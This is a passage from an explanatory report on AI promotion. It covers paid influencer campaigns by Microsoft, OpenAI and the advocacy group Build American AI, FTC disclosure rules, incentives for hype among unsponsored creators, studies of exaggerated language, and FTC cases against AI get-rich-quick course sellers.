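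Reporters can also help companies by treating AI's spread as inevitable. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found no systematic hype, but all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable even though its effects were uncertain. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. Readers who believe AI is coming whatever they do have less reason to ask whether it is useful enough to adopt.

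Vinsel's argument can be taken too far. An alarming claim isn't false just because a company benefits from it, and some claims that sounded like hype in 2021 have since come true. A warning to mathematicians that year that AI would soon solve problems they couldn't would have gone well beyond the evidence, but it would have been right. The argument is strongest for products such as emotion recognition, where the makers' claims are in doubt, and much weaker where tests have shown that a system can do what critics fear.

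Before publishing, reporters can check whether an AI product works as claimed. A reporter covering emotion-recognition software in job interviews could ask the maker for independent test results, find out how often the software is wrong, and talk to applicants it has rejected. The story might still alarm readers, but it wouldn't promote the software by assuming it works.

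## How companies and advocacy groups pay creators to promote AI

Many AI companies now pay creators to promote their products. This gives a company more control than it has over news coverage, since a reporter can test the product, quote its critics or ignore it. Advocacy groups with money from the AI industry also hire creators, usually to win support for a policy rather than to sell anything. Most of the known campaigns took place in the United States.

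### From a budget to a post

A paid campaign usually goes like this:

1. The sponsor decides how much to spend and whom it wants to reach, such as women under 35 or small businesses.
2. It often hires an agency that knows many creators and negotiates with them.
3. The sponsor or agency picks creators whose followers fit the target group. Software can help with this. In March 2026, YouTube launched a tool that uses Google's Gemini models to match advertisers with creators, according to Influence Weekly.
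4. The creators receive a brief, which may contain points to make and even sample sentences, or may leave them free to improvise.
5. Each creator makes one or more posts, often short videos in which they use the product for an everyday task.
6. The creator adds a disclosure, or should.
7. Followers watch, comment, complain or try the product.
8. The sponsor counts the views, clicks or downloads and decides whether to pay for more.

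Views are the easiest result to count, but clicks are more informative, since a view can mean that someone scrolled past after three seconds. Some agencies pay creators by the click. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation published in November 2026, describes how this seems to work at Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Each creator posts a shortened link, which sends readers through a tracking address with a code for the creator and the campaign, and then to the promoted page. Under terms that Urban Legend used in 2023, it paid creators for "conversions", which could be clicks, sign-ups or donations. Creators on such terms earn more from a post that makes people curious or angry than from a careful one that nobody clicks.

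Even with good tracking, a sponsor can't tell whether a video has changed anyone's mind about AI. Suppose a million people watch a video and 2,000 of them download a chatbot through its link. The sponsor doesn't know how many of the 2,000 would have downloaded it anyway, or whether the other 998,000 now like AI more or less. To find out, it would have to show the video to a random half of a group and then survey both halves. Sponsors can run such tests, but they have little reason to publish disappointing results.

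### Why a familiar creator may persuade people

Unlike the audience for most advertisements, a creator's followers chose to watch her, and after a few hundred videos about her personal life they may feel that they know her. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, says in its guidance that followers are more likely than other viewers to trust the people they follow. In Gioino's *Creator Deja Foxx says 2028 presidential hopefuls are already lining up* (2026), two creators go further and claim that influencers are better than traditional media at gaining trust, though they aren't neutral judges because they earn their living from that trust.

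Anindya Ghose, a marketing professor at New York University, was surprised that Microsoft had hired lifestyle influencers to promote a chatbot. But he thought some people would try a product because they knew the influencer well, even if they didn't find her very credible (Forgash, *Microsoft bets on influencers like Alix Earle to close the gap*, 2025).

Creators can also show what a chatbot is for, which is hard to do in a slogan. Many non-users say they have no need for AI, and some may never have seen it do anything they wanted done. A video of someone using a chatbot to plan a week of dinners could change that. But the creator picks the task, as a company does at a product launch, and can reshoot the video if the chatbot answers poorly.

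Some viewers may also not realize they are watching an advertisement. These are good reasons to expect paid creators to be persuasive, but measuring their effect requires experiments.

### What creators are paid

In February 2026, CNBC reported that Microsoft and Google had paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each to promote their AI tools over several months (summarized in Shibu, 2026, *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*). The deals typically cover a series of posts on platforms such as YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. Some creators also get travel, event invitations or early access to new tools.

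The $400,000 to $600,000 range may be unreliable because, as Aftermath points out, CNBC attributed it to one unnamed person familiar with the deals. It also describes the top of the market, and other reported offers are much smaller.

| Work | Reported fee | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Several months of posts for Microsoft or Google | $400,000–600,000 | One unnamed person, quoted by CNBC |
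| One post in a shorter campaign for an AI brand | Up to $100,000 | CNBC |
| Promotion of AI image generators | $20,000 | A creator who refused the offer |
| One TikTok video for an advocacy group, Build American AI | $5,000 | Marketing agencies' offers, reported by WIRED |

AJ Eckstein, who runs the agency Creator Match, told CNBC that some of the bigger companies have so much money that they don't care to negotiate. These companies also pay their own staff well for publicity. *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering up to $400,000 a year for a head of product communications. If CNBC's source is right, a popular creator can be paid more than that for a few months of part-time work.

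Ramp, a company that handles business spending and can see what its customers buy, reports in *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands* that creators receive about 1.5% of the average marketing budget, up from around 0.4% in 2023. Among AI and software companies, the share is 2.4%. These companies account for 28.2% of all spending on creators in Ramp's data, second only to consumer brands, with 43%.

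These figures cover only Ramp's customers, who may not be typical of American businesses. They also combine AI companies with other software companies, so some of the money probably went to promote products that have little to do with AI. The rise since 2023 is large enough that creators have almost certainly become more important to this group, but they still receive only 2.4% of its marketing spending.

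Businesses provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, but promoting AI to the public may help bring in those customers. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian suggests that the people who choose a company's software often first hear of an AI product as consumers. If so, a TikTok video that sells only a few subscriptions to students may eventually contribute to much larger sales to businesses.

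### Microsoft hires lifestyle influencers for Copilot

In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot had far fewer users than its rivals. Forgash reports that the Copilot family of assistants had 150 million monthly users, compared with 650 million for Google's Gemini and 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Microsoft sold plenty of software to offices but had trouble attracting people under 30, so it hired creators young people already watched.

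The best known of these creators was Alix Earle, who had 12.6 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, mostly thanks to videos of her talking about her life while getting ready to go out. She and Microsoft came up with ideas together, but she was free to improvise. In one video from May 2025, Earle, then 24, asked Copilot how to look younger because some followers had said she looked 40. Copilot recommended a good skincare routine. The video, whose caption called Copilot "my mentor & therapist", got 15.4 million views on TikTok.

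Microsoft also hired twin sisters Brigette and Danielle Pheloung, who post about fashion and beauty, to promote Copilot to women aged 18 to 34. They asked it for outfits in the style of the 1970s and 1980s, and it suggested Danielle stuff socks into her shirt as shoulder pads. Another creator, Brandon Edelman, asked it about dating and travel, and whether he would still owe his credit card debts if he died.

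None of this has much to do with office work, for which Copilot was best known. Microsoft wanted people to see it as a companion for everyday life. That claim is harder to support than one about productivity, since far fewer of the chatbot users in Pew's survey said chatbots made them happier than said chatbots helped their productivity. Earle was probably joking when she called Copilot her therapist, but a 16-year-old follower might have taken her seriously.

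The campaign drew hundreds of millions of views, but it's unclear how many people started using Copilot because of it. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, said influencers gave the company better value than traditional media and that it could see one of Earle's videos driving usage, but he gave no figures. One TikTok user commented that they had just downloaded Copilot, which suggests the videos persuaded at least one person. Ghose was "fairly certain" that the campaign was working, since he doubted Microsoft would otherwise continue it. That reasoning holds only if Microsoft was watching the results closely, and Eckstein's remark about companies that don't care to negotiate suggests that some sponsors spend less carefully.

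It was also much easier for Microsoft to attract attention than to catch up with ChatGPT. If one in every thousand views of Earle's skincare video had led to a new user, Microsoft would have gained about 15,000 users, or 0.01% of its existing users.

### OpenAI takes creators to a luxury resort

Around the first weekend of August 2026, OpenAI hosted a group of creators for two days at Wildflower Farms, a resort in New York's Hudson Valley. They took classes on ChatGPT Work, a newly launched set of tools. They also painted, met a beekeeper and ate dinners made with local produce. The guests took home OpenAI-branded canvas bags and jars of honey. SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* names several of them, mostly people who already posted about technology or careers. Their audiences were much smaller than Earle's. Justyn Berkovits, for example,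 who covers AI tools, had 171,000 followers on TikTok and 154,000 on Instagram.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Quartz that the event was meant to teach creators to use the tools so they could demonstrate them to their audiences. OpenAI also called such collaborations standard practice in the technology industry (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*). This claim has some support, since Anthropic had held a dinner for creators and Microsoft had taken some to the Super Bowl.

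OpenAI did not tell Business Insider whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel or required them to post, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report. At least one guest, Berkovits, wrote that ChatGPT had flown him out.

The reaction to OpenAI's influencer retreat was mostly hostile. Under a video by the creator Megan Lieu, the top comment was a joke about selling one's soul for two nights in a cabin. Other commenters told creators to film a tour of a data centre next. Marisa Chentakul deleted her post from X after replies accused OpenAI of destroying the environment. Maclang reports in *OpenAI's Influencer Retreat Flop Is a Warning for AI Brands* that two videos criticizing the trip drew more than 500,000 views between them, while individual guests' posts got far fewer. Many people must therefore have heard about the retreat from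 its critics.

In the reported complaints, people objected to the energy and water that data centres use, the jobs AI might eliminate, and OpenAI's $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. OpenAI was also close to a $500 billion deal for a data centre in Ohio at the time. Few of the complaints were about whether ChatGPT Work was any good. The creators were promoting its usefulness to individuals, so even a flawless demonstration could have left the critics' objections about benefit to society unanswered.

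Grace McCarrick, a guest who gives advice on workplace skills, wrote on LinkedIn that she "genuinely had no idea that people were this anti-AI". She pointed out that her critics used smartphones and Amazon, and said that people in the real world didn't behave this way. Angry commenters aren't a random sample of the public, but half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, so a creator who posts about it to a general audience should expect some objections.

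The luxury setting probably made the backlash worse. In The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* (2026), Meredith Lynch, a creator who covers politics and pop culture, says a dinner for Claude would have bothered her less than a luxury resort. She called the retreat a "propaganda trip" meant to make an unpopular technology look beautiful. Andrew Yeung, who comments on the creator business, thought OpenAI should have spent the money on teaching the public about AI.

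Yeung guessed that the trip cost $10,000 per person. Guests' photos showed a dining table for about 30, which would put the total near $300,000, less than the reported price of a single long-term deal with Microsoft or Google. For a company of OpenAI's size, the bad publicity mattered more than the cost, but it doesn't seem to have put OpenAI off working with creators. In late September, *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*, in Tom's Guide, said the company was reportedly increasing its use of influencers.

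### Build American AI wants votes, not users

Build American AI is a nonprofit that campaigns for the AI industry's preferred laws. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC supports and opposes candidates, while Build American AI runs advertisements about issues. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the nonprofit's main aim at launch was to have the federal government regulate AI instead of the states, and that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026. As a nonprofit, Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

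In spring 2026, the agency SM4 offered creators money on the group's behalf to talk about AI and China. It approached the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who wrote about the campaign for WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reprints long passages from her article. The organization campaigns against big technology companies, so its own commentary is hostile, but the details come from Lorenz, who confirmed them with several other creators.

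An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". The group's sample message presented the client's talking points as if the speaker had just found out how determined China was to overtake the United States in AI. It warned that China might get her and her children's personal data and take American jobs.

Some of the finished posts were much gentler. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, said in a video that AI helps her stay organized and that it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that America should invest in AI to lead in innovation and create jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. Viewers who agreed with Linke that AI is useful may have accepted her political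 message without much thought.

Build American AI chose creators for their politics as well as their subjects. It began with left-leaning women who posted about family and lifestyle, and its briefing document said it now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business leaders and men. This makes sense because the group needs support from both parties. Left-leaning voters may distrust an industry with close ties to the Trump administration, and they might also have distrusted the videos if they had known who was paying for them.

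Right-wing creators have promoted similar messages on X. Model Republic's investigation identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to share links in at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. The articles they promoted defended chip sales to China, attacked "AI doomers", or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts gave no sign of payment, but one was labeled an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Some of the articles also appeared to be paid promotion. For example, four of the five from the website Trending Politics were filed under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Readers who followed a paid post to a paid article could therefore have mistaken them for two independent opinions.

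The evidence for payment is mostly indirect. Model Republic traced the links to tracking addresses that it connects with Urban Legend, which declined to comment. Model Republic is also tied to the Midas Project, a watchdog that has clashed with Leading the Future. But the links are public, so others can check them. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links invited her followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend too.

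Sources also disagree about how far OpenAI backs this kind of campaign. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI states that it has given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman's support for Leading the Future is personal. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one of the super PAC's operatives described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Federal filings show that Brockman and his wife gave $12.5 million each, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Their combined $25 million is about a third of the $75.8 million the super PAC had received by the end of June 2026. Seven OpenAI employees have given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that wants stricter safety rules.

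Nobody has published evidence on whether the videos changed opinions about China or AI regulation. In August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was starting a new campaign supporting data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

### Creators who turn the money down

Jack Lepiarz, who has more than seven million followers, told CNBC that he immediately rejects any deal that involves AI. He turned down the $20,000 offer to promote image generators, and said he would have refused more, because he couldn't support something that would make it "harder for normal people to make a living". He was objecting to the effect on jobs rather than the quality of the product, and an image generator that worked perfectly would, if anything, threaten more jobs.

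Other creators object to AI's environmental impact. Charlee Remitz said it was immoral to go on OpenAI's trip when people like her had spent June campaigning, unpaid, for restrictions on data centres. Some may also refuse for commercial reasons. The creator Carmen Vicente describes an "influencer cliff". Creators get bigger offers as they gain followers, but they lose the trust that made them worth hiring if they accept. A creator with millions of loyal followers might sensibly decide that $20,000 isn't worth losing their trust.

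It's hard to tell how common refusals are, because OpenAI wouldn't disclose how many people had turned down its invitation, and the news doesn't cover creators who simply ignore an email. Since a sponsor can offer the money to someone else, viewers may see many creators praising a chatbot without learning that others declined to.

### What the law requires, and where it stops

In the United States, the FTC treats a paid recommendation as an endorsement and expects the creator to disclose any connection with the advertiser that would affect how people judge it. These connections include payment, free products, free travel, and family or employment ties. A creator who accepts a free trip with no obligation to post should still disclose it if she writes about the product. She doesn't have to reveal how much she earned, but if she received both a free product and a fee, mentioning only the product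 isn't enough.

People also have to be able to notice the disclosure. The FTC's staff recommend putting it in the video itself, and making it both spoken and written if the endorsement is. They consider a disclosure in a TikTok caption very unlikely to be clear enough, because the text is small and easy to miss. Tagging or thanking the company doesn't count as a disclosure. Every promotional post needs its own label, since people may not have seen the others.

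Some of the AI posts met these standards better than others. Berkovits said that ChatGPT flew him out for a brand trip, which made the connection fairly clear, at least if the trip was all he received. Another guest made it less clear, writing that she "got to go to summer camp with" OpenAI and tagging the company. Earle's caption included the hashtag #copilotpartner. This disclosure looks weak on its own, because the FTC's staff warn that people may overlook or misunderstand a disclosure inside a longer hashtag, but the video may also have carried a clearer label.

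The rules also apply to what creators claim. An endorsement has to be honest, and a company can't use it to make a claim that it couldn't legally make itself. If an advertisement features someone's unusually good results and the company can't prove they are typical, it must say what most people can expect. This matters for AI because people are often wrong about how much time it saves them. A creator might sincerely believe that a chatbot saves her ten hours a week, but its maker would still need evidence to advertise that figure.

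The FTC's guides explain how it interprets a general ban on deceptive advertising, but they don't have the force of law. The FTC decides case by case whether to act. When it does, it usually pursues advertisers and their ad agencies rather than creators, though it may pursue a creator who ignores warnings.

Political messages are the biggest gap in the disclosure rules. The FTC has no authority over political advertisements, so its rules probably don't cover a video that asks people to support American AI without recommending a product. Federal election law has its own rules, but they mainly concern candidates and fundraising, and Build American AI's sample message mentioned neither. Linke and Madson labelled their posts anyway. The word "ad" gives viewers most of what they need in a Copilot advertisement, because they can see which company benefits, but very little in a video about beating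 China, where the sponsor could be a chipmaker, a political party or the government.

The FTC's guidance notes that Britain and many other countries have similar rules on endorsements. The FTC expects foreign creators to follow American rules if Americans are likely to see their posts. British and EU consumer law differs in specifically banning companies from using paid editorial content to promote a product without disclosing the payment. Regulators there don't have to show that a post misled anyone, whereas the FTC asks whether it would mislead a significant minority of consumers.

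The EU also has stricter rules for political messages. Since October 2025, political advertisements there have had to name their sponsor, including paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. If an industry group paid a creator in Madrid to argue against a new AI law, her followers would have a right to know which group had paid her.

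## Creators who earn from AI content without a sponsor

A creator can have a financial reason to exaggerate about AI even if no AI company sponsors her. She may earn money from advertisements around her videos, sales commissions, newsletter subscriptions or a course. Some of these creators talk about AI, while others use it to make posts about other subjects, such as history or health.

### What each kind of income rewards

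YouTube shares some of its advertising revenue with creators, and how much they earn depends on the attention their videos get. A video that ridicules a chatbot should therefore earn about as much as one that praises it if both get 100,000 views.

Affiliate links give creators a financial reason to praise products. A creator earns a commission when a follower buys something through her link, so a reviewer who tells people not to buy a $20-a-month chatbot earns nothing from her link to it. These links are a borderline case of sponsorship because the AI company pays the creator, but only after a sale and often without having chosen her.

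Newsletter writers who charge for subscriptions have an incentive to publish whatever keeps readers paying, and accuracy may help with that. Course sellers probably have the strongest reason to exaggerate, because their customers have to believe that AI can make them money and that they need help to do it.

Creators can also combine these sources of income. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) points out that people may have substantial financial reasons to keep posting even if YouTube bars them from advertising revenue.

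AI makes some of this work very cheap. *A Preliminary Exploration of YouTubers' Use of Generative-AI in Content Creation* (2024) found that about 20% of the early how-to videos it examined dealt with marketing. One use was to have a chatbot write product reviews for affiliate sites. These reviews can earn commissions even though they are worth little to buyers, since the chatbot has never used the product.

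Platforms mostly don't penalize creators for using AI. YouTube says that labelling a video as AI-generated doesn't limit its audience or its eligibility to earn money, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026). But *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit don't let people make money from AI-generated content.

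*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed nearly a million LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words and found that those written with AI tended to get more reactions and comments. This association doesn't show that AI caused the extra engagement, since people who use AI to write posts may also work harder at getting noticed.

### Do exaggerated claims get more attention?

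Suppose two creators test the same new chatbot. One spends a week on it and reports that it writes good emails but makes mistakes in spreadsheets. The other posts "this changes everything" an hour after launch. A third, who hasn't tested it, replies that it is worthless. A platform that ranks posts by clicks and comments may well favour the last two posts, because people want to share them or argue with them.

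*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that YouTube videos about entertaining and practical uses of AI tended to get more views, likes and comments, while videos about ethical controversies such as AI art attracted many comments. Highly technical videos did less well on other measures, including the creator's number of subscribers.

Publishing quickly probably matters too. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted weekly posts about five families of AI models between January 2025 and August 2026. For four of the five, discussion jumped after a launch or a scandal and then fell back. Posts about the fifth, Claude, rose in early 2026 and stayed high. A reviewer who spends three weeks testing a model may therefore publish after most people have stopped talking about it. The study didn't measure views or income,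 so it doesn't show that faster creators earn more.

The most direct measurement of exaggerated language comes from Yu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* They collected 13,060 posts from 330 accounts on six platforms in July 2026. AI was one of ten subjects, alongside others such as finance and health. Software searched for suspicious phrases, and a language model then judged whether each flagged post used any of five techniques:

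- inflating importance ("changes everything")
- making readers afraid for their own jobs, money or future ("you will be left behind")
- claiming exclusive knowledge ("nobody is talking about this")
- using loaded words ("catastrophic")
- creating urgency ("BREAKING")

The researchers worked out what percentage of an account's posts used each technique and averaged the five percentages. The average was 7.74% on X, 3.30% on YouTube and 0.78% for newsletters and similar feeds. Claims of inflated importance were most common on YouTube. Outside X, the subject made little difference, so there is no sign that creators on the other platforms exaggerated more about AI than about other subjects.

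X's score also includes the top five replies under each post. Creators' own posts on X were no more exaggerated than those on YouTube or Bluesky, but the replies contained 3.5 times as much exaggeration as the posts they answered. This was largely because the replies were longer, though they were still 1.5 times as exaggerated at equal length. People scrolling through X may therefore blame creators for hype that came from other users.

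Yu and colleagues found that exaggerated posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform, got modestly more engagement than other posts from the same account. Comparing posts from the same account gives better evidence that exaggeration is rewarded than comparing different accounts, because a famous creator gets more engagement whatever she writes. But the study covered posts on all subjects, not just AI.

The scores are rough. When the system flagged a post for inflating importance, human annotators agreed only about 41% of the time, and they almost never agreed when it flagged fear. It also looked for exaggerated wording without checking the evidence, so it could flag a strong claim about a discovery even if the claim was accurate. The researchers picked accounts to cover a range of styles, so the scores don't describe each platform as a whole.

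### Popular videos don't always need hype

*How YouTube Frames ChatGPT Use in Education* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 videos about learning with ChatGPT, excluding advertisements and sponsored content. It sorted the videos by how each mainly presented ChatGPT.

| ChatGPT as… | Videos | Median views per day | Titles with urgent language | Passages calling ChatGPT harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
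| A tutor that explains | 25 | 0.27 | 20% | 3.8% |
| A partner for practice | 10 | 20.87 | 10% | 0.9% |
| A tool that produces the work | 17 | 14.34 | 41% | 19.3% |

Sharmin and colleagues conclude that videos about quick results reach far more learners than those that encourage deeper engagement. The tutor videos support this, but the practice videos, which taught people to quiz themselves or hold conversations in English, had the highest median views of all and rarely had urgent titles. There were only ten practice videos, and views varied hugely within each group, so these figures don't establish that practice videos are more popular. They do suggest that a creator can find an audience without promising to do people's homework.

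The videos that promoted ChatGPT as a way to get work done also contained the most warnings about it. Some of the most popular comments on these videos were also critical. One, with 1,301 likes, said ChatGPT "will destroy your brain" if it always does the work. Most of the widely liked comments came from a single video, so they are weak evidence of what viewers in general thought.

### Accounts that post almost nothing but generated video

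Other creators use AI to make large numbers of videos, hoping a few will go viral. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, investigated such accounts for the research group AI Forensics in June 2025. They opened new TikTok and Instagram accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland and searched for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health, #history and #pope. Two people examined the top 30 results for each search without seeing the captions or AI labels.

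About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. The Instagram share is 4.9% in the report's text, but the report's counts for the three countries (19 of 690 results) come to about 3%.

The researchers then checked who had posted the AI content, and called an account "agentic" if its ten most recent posts were all generated imagery. Such accounts had posted 121 of the 140 different AI videos found on TikTok (86%), but only 2 of the 13 AI posts on Instagram. A person could make and post ten AI videos in a row by hand, so the label "agentic" doesn't prove that software ran these accounts.

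Stanusch and colleagues classified 153 accounts by the kind of content they posted. Some posted variations on one idea, such as Donald Trump as a toddler, while others posted whatever was popular. One account switched from crime stories to weight-loss advertisements, perhaps to make money from its existing followers. The researchers also give three examples of accounts that advertised products with generated pictures or promoted guides to earning money from AI content. They don't report how many of the 153 sold such guides, or whether anyone earned money by following them.

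The researchers searched on only a few days in three countries and chose some topics because AI images about them had already gone viral, so the findings can't show how much of ordinary feeds is AI content. The researchers also had no data on the accounts' income, so profit is a plausible but unproven motive. Generated videos were shared about 1.15 times as often as others on TikTok. This advantage is fairly small, but it could still be profitable if the videos cost almost nothing to make.

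### Courses and shops that promise income from AI

The clearest false promises are about how much money people can earn with AI. In August 2023 the FTC sued Automators AI, which sold AI-assisted online shops and lessons in running them. The FTC said most clients lost significant amounts of money. In September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the companies, three of which sold income schemes: FBA Machine, Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders. The table compares them with four later cases.

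| Seller and year of complaint | Promise | What buyers paid or lost | What buyers got, according to the FTC | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine, 2024 | Guaranteed income from online shops using AI software | Over $15 million in total | Not the promised income | Ban; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Ascend Ecom, 2024 | Thousands of dollars a month from AI-powered shops | Tens of thousands of dollars each, plus stock | Virtually nobody earned the advertised income | Ban; $25 million judgment, partly suspended |
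| Ecommerce Empire Builders, 2024 | An "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" | Almost $2,000 for training, or tens of thousands for a ready-made shop | The promised profits didn't appear | Ban; assets to go towards refunds |
| Growth Cave, 2025 | Significant income from several kinds of business | Thousands each, nearly $50 million in total | Results that regularly fell short | Bans; $48.6 million judgments, partly suspended |
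| Click Profit, 2025 | Up to millions in "passive income" from online shops | Tens of thousands each | Most earned little or nothing | Bans; judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, partly suspended |
| Air AI, 2025 | Substantial earnings and a refund guarantee | Up to $250,000 each | Unfounded earnings claims and refused refunds | Ban; $18 million judgment, but only $50,000 to pay |
| Publishing.com, 2026 | $1,000 to $3,000 a month from e-books and audiobooks | Up to $1,995 for the AI course | Most never earned the promised income | $1.5 million; no ban |

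All seven sellers settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations at trial. The table also covers only companies the agency chose to pursue, so it can't show how many sellers of AI courses are honest.

Most of these schemes offered AI as the reason ordinary people could make money without much work or experience. According to the FTC, Ascend said it used AI to maximize its clients' success and required them to buy tens of thousands of dollars' worth of inventory. "Virtually none" of them earned the advertised income, according to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024). Click Profit promoted an "AI supercomputer", according to Mondaq, but the FTC alleged that its claims to use advanced AI were false. AI was less central to the Growth Cave case, in which the FTC complained mainly about promises of income, although the settlement also bans misleading claims about AI.

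Some of the promises should have raised suspicion regardless of what the software could do. Air AI told customers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days, according to AI Law Wiki. The FTC says some customers lost as much as $250,000, Thrift reports in *FTC Bans Air AI From Selling Business Opportunities* (2026).

Publishing.com is the latest case and the one most like an ordinary creator's business. The FTC says it drew people in with free online videos and then sold them its AI Publishing Academy course. An email from the chief executive, Christian Mikkelsen, offered the "EXACT system" that hundreds of his students supposedly used to make $1,000 to $3,000 a month. At that rate, a $1,995 course would pay for itself within two months. But students who use AI to produce books faster compete with one another for readers, so a method that works for early students may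 not work once thousands more are using it.

According to the complaint, Publishing.com offered cash and prizes for positive testimonials, and sometimes gave refunds only to customers who praised the course. Some reviews came from employees or from relatives of Mikkelsen and his brother Rasmus, who ran the company with him. The FTC has since finalized the settlement, which requires the company to have evidence for any earnings it advertises and to disclose its connections with reviewers.

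The payments look small. Entrepreneur's *A Company That Made $50M Selling Side Hustle Courses on AI Book Writing Is Under Federal Investigation* puts Publishing.com's sales at $50 million, so its $1.5 million payment is about 3% of sales. Air AI's operators have to pay less than 0.3% of the judgment against them, because the FTC accepted that they couldn't afford the rest. Bans probably deter more than these payments, since they stop the same people from legally starting another scheme.

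These cases are weak evidence about whether AI is useful for anything else. Someone who lost $30,000 on an online shop hasn't learned whether a chatbot could help with her emails, though it would be understandable if she no longer trusted people who promote AI.

### Teachers, testers and critics

Many creators explain how to use AI without promising an income. In 35 of the 52 videos that Sharmin and colleagues analysed, ChatGPT was mainly a tutor or a practice partner. One creator told viewers to use it as a "wise tutor" that asks questions, and another recorded her conversations with it so she could listen for her own mistakes in English. Viewers can try both methods right away for free. The researchers searched for phrases such as "ChatGPT as a tutor" and removed videos about plagiarism, so the two-thirds share in their sample is not a fair estimate of how many YouTube videos about AI teach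 something useful.

*Generative Knowledge Production Pipeline Driven by Academic Influencers* (2025) examined YouTube tutorials on using ChatGPT to prepare academic papers, and found that the longer ones gave detailed, step-by-step guidance like that in traditional writing tutorials. But clear instructions don't guarantee good results. To find out whether a method works, a creator would have to choose the tasks in advance, run each one several times and show the failures along with the successes. Careful independent tests are valuable because few viewers have time to do this themselves.

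Critical creators can protect people from false claims long before a regulator acts. The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 over misleading promises that it says the company had been making since at least February 2023. A creator who bought the service during that time and showed what it did could have saved other people a lot of money. Sellers have good reason to fear such reviews. According to the FTC, Ascend tried to stop customers from posting complaints, and Click Profit threatened customers and used illegal contract terms to suppress truthful negative reviews.

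Critics of AI also earn from attention. Critics of OpenAI's retreat, for example, got far more views than individual guests did. That doesn't make their criticism wrong, but someone whose followers expect her to expose AI as a fraud may lose some of them if she admits that a new model works well, just as an enthusiast may lose followers by admitting that one doesn't.

No content analysis from 2025 or 2026 measures well how much creators praise or criticize AI overall. Sharmin and colleagues studied a few videos about one use of one chatbot, Yu and colleagues measured exaggeration without separating praise from criticism, and Huynh and colleagues counted posts without classifying their tone. It is therefore unclear whether creators without sponsors make AI look more or less useful than it is. To find out, researchers would need to take a random sample of AI videos, weighted by views, and record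 what each video claims, how its creator earns money, and whether the claims were supported at the time.

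## Whether exposure to hype changes opinion

People who watch a lot of videos about AI may like it more than people who watch none. This could be because the videos changed their minds, or because they already liked AI and looked for videos about it. To find out which, researchers have to decide at random who sees what. The few who have done this found that a single text can change what people say about AI, at least for a short time, but there is much less evidence that the change lasts.

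### Why surveys of media habits prove little

People choose what they watch, and outlets follow their audiences. An editor whose readers distrust technology companies has a good reason to run critical stories about AI, because those readers will click on them. The readers' opinions then shape the coverage, but a survey would find the same correlation if the coverage had shaped their opinions. Sometimes a third factor explains both what people read and what they think. A software engineer's job, for example, may lead her both to read about AI and to like it.

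The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that public opinion differs between European countries where the media frame AI differently. Those countries also have different job markets and politics, so comparing them can't show by itself whether media framing changes opinion.

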